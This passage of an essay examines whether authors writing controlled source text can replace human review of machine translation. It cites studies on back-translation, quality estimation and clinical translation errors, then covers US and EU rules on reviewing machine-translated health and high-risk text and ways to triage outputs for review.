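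The best reason to involve the author is that often nobody else knows what a sentence was supposed to mean. English uses "uncle" for both a father's brother and a mother's brother, but Chinese has separate words for them. A translator of "Your uncle's illness may run in the family" has to choose one, and a reviewer fluent in both languages can't tell whether the choice was right. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* describes the general problem. A faithful translation keeps an ambiguity if the other language allows it, but sometimes every natural translation has to add information that the source lacks.

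Such gaps are common even in text that many people have used. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined 250 school mathematics problems that laboratories use to compare models across languages, and reworded 22 of the English originals (8.8%) to remove ambiguities or make them clearer. One problem asked for a length of time but did not specify that the answer should be in minutes.

They found most of the ambiguous problems by looking at wrong answers after translation, which weakens the case for relying on the author alone. Authors have the missing information, but they don't notice it is missing because they read their own sentences with the intended meaning in mind.

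### Noticing, stopping and answering for an error

Whoever oversees a machine has to notice its errors, stop them before they do harm, and answer for the ones that get through. Input rules take effect before the output exists, so they can make errors less likely but can't detect the ones that still happen. They can stop a risky sentence only if the system refuses input that breaks them, as METEO did when it sent unfamiliar sentences to translators. Even then, an ordinary-looking sentence that the software mistranslates gets through.

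In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from real hospital discharge notes into Chinese, and bilingual doctors rated the risk of each translation. One English sentence, for a patient with epilepsy, ran two statements together without punctuation and used the hospital shorthand "clonazepam bridge" for a short course of that drug. The Chinese version read roughly as "seizure of seizure" and "Clonazepam-am-bridge", and the doctors rated it life-threatening. A checker that rejected missing punctuation and jargon would have stopped this sentence.

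It would have passed "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee", which is short, grammatical and free of slang, but the doctors rated its translation a high risk.

Only a person or an organization can answer for errors. Authors can reasonably answer for what they wrote, but not in the same way for Chinese output that they never saw and couldn't have read.

### Checking a translation without knowing the language

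Authors have ways to check a translation they can't read. The most common is back-translation, in which software translates the output back into the author's language so that the author can compare it with the original. Another is to show the author a quality estimation score or label.

Mehandru and colleagues tested back-translation and quality estimation with 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors saw each English sentence with its Chinese translation and first decided without help whether they would give the translation to a patient. Then 35 of them also saw a back-translation, and 30 saw a label based on a quality estimation score. The table shows, for some of the sentences, how many doctors made the right decision.

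| Sentence | Risk of the translation | Right with back-translation | Right with quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The article lists six of the nine sentences whose translations posed a moderate risk or worse. On those six, doctors with back-translations were right 87% of the time on average, compared with 46% for doctors with labels. Doctors may have done less well on the three unlisted sentences. The quality estimation program had given its best label to two of the nine risky translations, so some doctors were following bad advice.

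However, on a score that combines the doctors' decisions with how sure they were, back-translation did not help overall, while labels did. Labels worked better for good translations, and back-translation worked better for bad ones. Back-translation probably made the doctors more suspicious of all the translations, which is useful if a translator is available for the sentences they reject.

Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021, *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*) found in an experiment that back-translation made users more confident in translations from English into Czech and Estonian but didn't improve the translations. An author who feels reassured and publishes the same text is worse off than one who knows the risk.

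In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish to decide whether 20 translated messages about COVID-19 were safe to share. Ten were safe, and the other ten had errors that called for a bilingual reviewer. Participants made their decisions with one of four kinds of help. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Help | Right decisions |
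|---|---|
| Suspected errors highlighted in the Spanish | 64.7% |
| A language model's explanation of the quality | 69.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% |

For the table, a program wrote questions about the English message and answered each one twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation, so participants could quickly see where the answers differed. The explanations most often led people to change a right decision to a wrong one, in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7.2% for back-translation.

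People were better at recognizing good translations than bad ones, except when they had the explanations. People who used back-translation were wrong in 28% of all decisions, so they must have approved more than 28% of the bad translations.

Back-translation also hides some errors. *AskQE* (2025) found that 87% to 90% of planted critical errors were still visible in the back-translation, with GPT-4 as the judge. Even a perfectly attentive author would have missed the rest. In Oksanen's test, a model's back-translations revealed 94% of weakened obligations ("must" changed to "should") before it was trained on the manufacturer's manuals, and only 30% afterward. For example, the trained model translated an Estonian sentence saying that used oil "should" be collected back into English with the correct "must", which hid the error.

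Back-translation also removes most of the saving from making the author responsible, because an author whose text is translated into 20 languages has to read 20 back-translations. Reading them is a form of output review, so a company that relies on back-translation is still reviewing its output, but with a reviewer who can't read the language.

Software that compares the two texts directly would take less of the author's time. Oksanen's trained checker, combined with a simple comparison of numbers and units, found 97% of planted errors of five kinds and raised alerts on 4% of unaltered text. The checker alone also found 97% of errors of a sixth kind, removed conditions. With a 4% alert rate, an author checking 1,000 sentences in 20 languages would look at about 800 alerts instead of 20,000 translations. But 19 of the 20 alerts that Oksanen examined on real Finnish text were false, and sorting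 those out takes someone who reads Finnish.

### Writers who don't follow the rules

Even trained professionals often depart from a controlled language, as pilots and Canada's weather forecasters did. A checker that blocks publication can enforce the rules it can test, but some of Caterpillar's authors found ways around the company's checker.

Companies have published few measurements of how much longer controlled writing takes, although the extra time strongly affects the cost comparison. If clarifying a sentence takes two minutes instead of five, having the author do it becomes the cheaper way to remove an error at seven languages instead of 16. A company can measure the extra time by timing its own authors on a few pages with the checker and a few without it.

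Members of the public won't learn a controlled language, but the service can restrict their input for them with a form, a template or a question about an unclear request. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives two conditions for a successful clarification. The clarified request must have exactly one answer, and it must still be a possible meaning of the original. For example, "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" could refer to several films. Specifying the 1967 animated film satisfies both conditions. Asking who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film satisfies only the first, because that is a different question.

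Most people can choose between two films without training. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) reports that research on ambiguity is shifting toward systems that resolve it by interacting with the user. The weak point is detecting when a question is needed, because if a model produces the same wrong reading every time, its answers don't show that the request was unclear.

Forms and questions also move responsibility from the user to the form's designer. This is an improvement because the designer can test the form on many requests and change it, while a user who typed one sentence can do neither.

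### Who gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) used the term for people who take the blame when a highly automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, and from media coverage of them. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to the version published by EPIC, an organization of ethnographers in industry.

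An author whose text goes through a rule checker is easy to blame for errors in the output. The checker's log contains the author's name, the sentence and the time of approval, but not the vendor who trained the translation model or the manager who decided to do without reviewers. The log helps a company find the cause of an error, but it also makes it easy to stop the investigation at the author.

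Authors do control the source, and one who writes 85 Nm for a bolt that needs 58 Nm has made a mistake that no translator should be expected to catch. It seems fair to divide responsibility according to control, with authors answering for the source and the company for choosing the software and publishing its output unread. In a disputed case, the company could give the source to a competent translator. If the translator makes the same mistake, the source was at fault.

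Output reviewers can end up in the same position as authors. A reviewer with ten seconds per sentence has as little control over the output as an author who can't read Chinese, and a signature makes the reviewer just as easy to blame. Requiring a human in the process therefore protects readers only if that person has the time and skill to check the text and the authority to stop it.

### What the law requires

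US law on health care puts the duty on the output side. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, including discrimination against people with limited English. Its regulations, in the eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the government's online edition of federal rules, require a qualified human translator to review a machine translation in any of three cases, according to the text current on July 20, 2026:

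- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A controlled language could help only with the last of these. A hospital that writes plainly might avoid technical language, but accuracy is still essential in a sentence as plain as "Take two tablets a day." The rule also gives the duty to the hospital or other provider, and it doesn't let a provider replace the review with a well-written source.

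*AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (Nguyen, 2026), a law firm's summary, notes that many health care documents meet at least one of the conditions. But in 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services decided against requiring review of every machine translation. In a letter that December, it allowed translators to check the text afterwards in an emergency, as soon as practicable, and advised providers to warn patients that the text might contain errors.

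The department justified the requirement partly with research. According to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, the department concluded that all the studies it reviewed had found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". Those studies tested older systems, so this argument is now weaker. The department also argued that inaccurate translations can still have serious consequences, which remains true at lower error rates.

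Enforcement is mostly up to the government. Under Title VI, the 1964 civil rights provision on which Section 1557 partly rests, individuals can sue only over intentional discrimination (National Health Law Program, *Title VI and Section 1557 Language Access Requirements*, 2025). Federal agencies can also act on unintentional discrimination, which a badly translated leaflet is more likely to be.

Texas requires disclosure when a provider uses AI in care. California requires a disclaimer on AI messages to patients unless a human has reviewed them, so there too, only review of the output removes the obligation. A California bill, AB 1242, would exclude AI output that no human has reviewed from the legal definition of a translation. It was still pending when Nguyen wrote in May 2026.

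The EU's AI Act treats input and oversight as separate duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, so good input doesn't release anyone from the oversight duties. Under Article 26, an organization that uses such a system must make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The article also requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that those people can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

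Article 14 is less strict than the US rule in that it doesn't generally require a person to check each output. It also won't cover most translation. The Act's preamble gives translating initial documents as an example of preparatory work that may not count as high-risk. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and welfare decisions, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

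Standards for machinery manuals also address both the source text and its translation. Oksanen notes that ISO 20607 calls for text that is easy to translate, without negative words or words that weaken an instruction. IEC/IEEE 82079-1 recommends that translators who are native speakers of the target language and know the product review the translations. Neither standard mentions machine translation.

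### Reviewing part of the output

A company that can't review all its AI output can choose which parts to review. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, compared ways to make that choice. Three language models translated 15,493 passages from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, and a panel of stronger models judged a sample of the results. About 2.9% of the translations had a major error, such as a reversed meaning or an important omission.

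The table applies Metzger's results to 1,000 translations with 29 major errors. It assumes that the reviewer corrects every major error in the passages they read.

| Method | Translations reviewed | Major errors left |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 29 |
| Review a random fifth | 200 | 23 |
| Review the fifth with the most unusual source text | 200 | 15 |
| Review the fifth that stronger models scored worst | 200 | about 2 to 8 |
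| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 |

In the third row, a program ranks the Pali passages by how rare their words are and how little they resemble other passages, before any model has translated them. A company can therefore use the source alone to choose which passages to review, although 76% of the passages selected this way for review had no error. Ranking passages takes less work than rewriting them, and it can't make a good translation worse.

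The range in the fourth row comes from two imperfect tests. Models stronger than the translators caught 95% of the major errors in the first test, but the same three models had also been used to define the errors, which inflates the figure. They caught 74% in the second, where Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, judged 500 passages. That figure probably understates their performance because many of the passages were deliberately difficult. Scoring models about as strong as the translators caught only 56% on the second test. A company that already translates with the best available model has no stronger one to check its translations.

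Another approach is to review the passages where a mistake would do the most harm, regardless of where the software is likely to make one. The amount of review depends on how many passages qualify, and people can misjudge which ones do. A hospital might check every sentence that mentions a drug or a dose. In Mehandru's discharge notes, that would have covered the epilepsy drugs and the antibiotics, but not the drained knee or the advice to drink fluids, whose translations were also risky.

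Random sampling is the cheapest option, but checking 300 out of 100,000 outputs fixes only about 0.3% of the errors. It also measures the error rate and shows authors which of their sentences produce errors. If the same English sentence fails in several languages, the problem is probably in the English, and one rewrite may fix all of them. Authors can then be held to a standard they can realistically meet.

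With pre-approved phrases, review happens before publication. If a hospital writes 500 standard discharge sentences and has translators check them in 20 languages, that takes 10,000 checks. If it gives out 100 translated notes a day, averaging 6.5 sentences each, reviewing every sentence would take the same number of checks in about 15 days. Once checked, the phrases need little further review until somebody changes them, and the remaining errors come mostly from choosing the wrong phrase or filling in the wrong drug or date.

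The list of phrases can't cover every patient, so a translator has to be available when a doctor needs a sentence that isn't on it. If getting a translator takes an hour, a busy doctor may choose the closest phrase on the list instead, and the patient will receive the wrong instruction even though the translation is correct.
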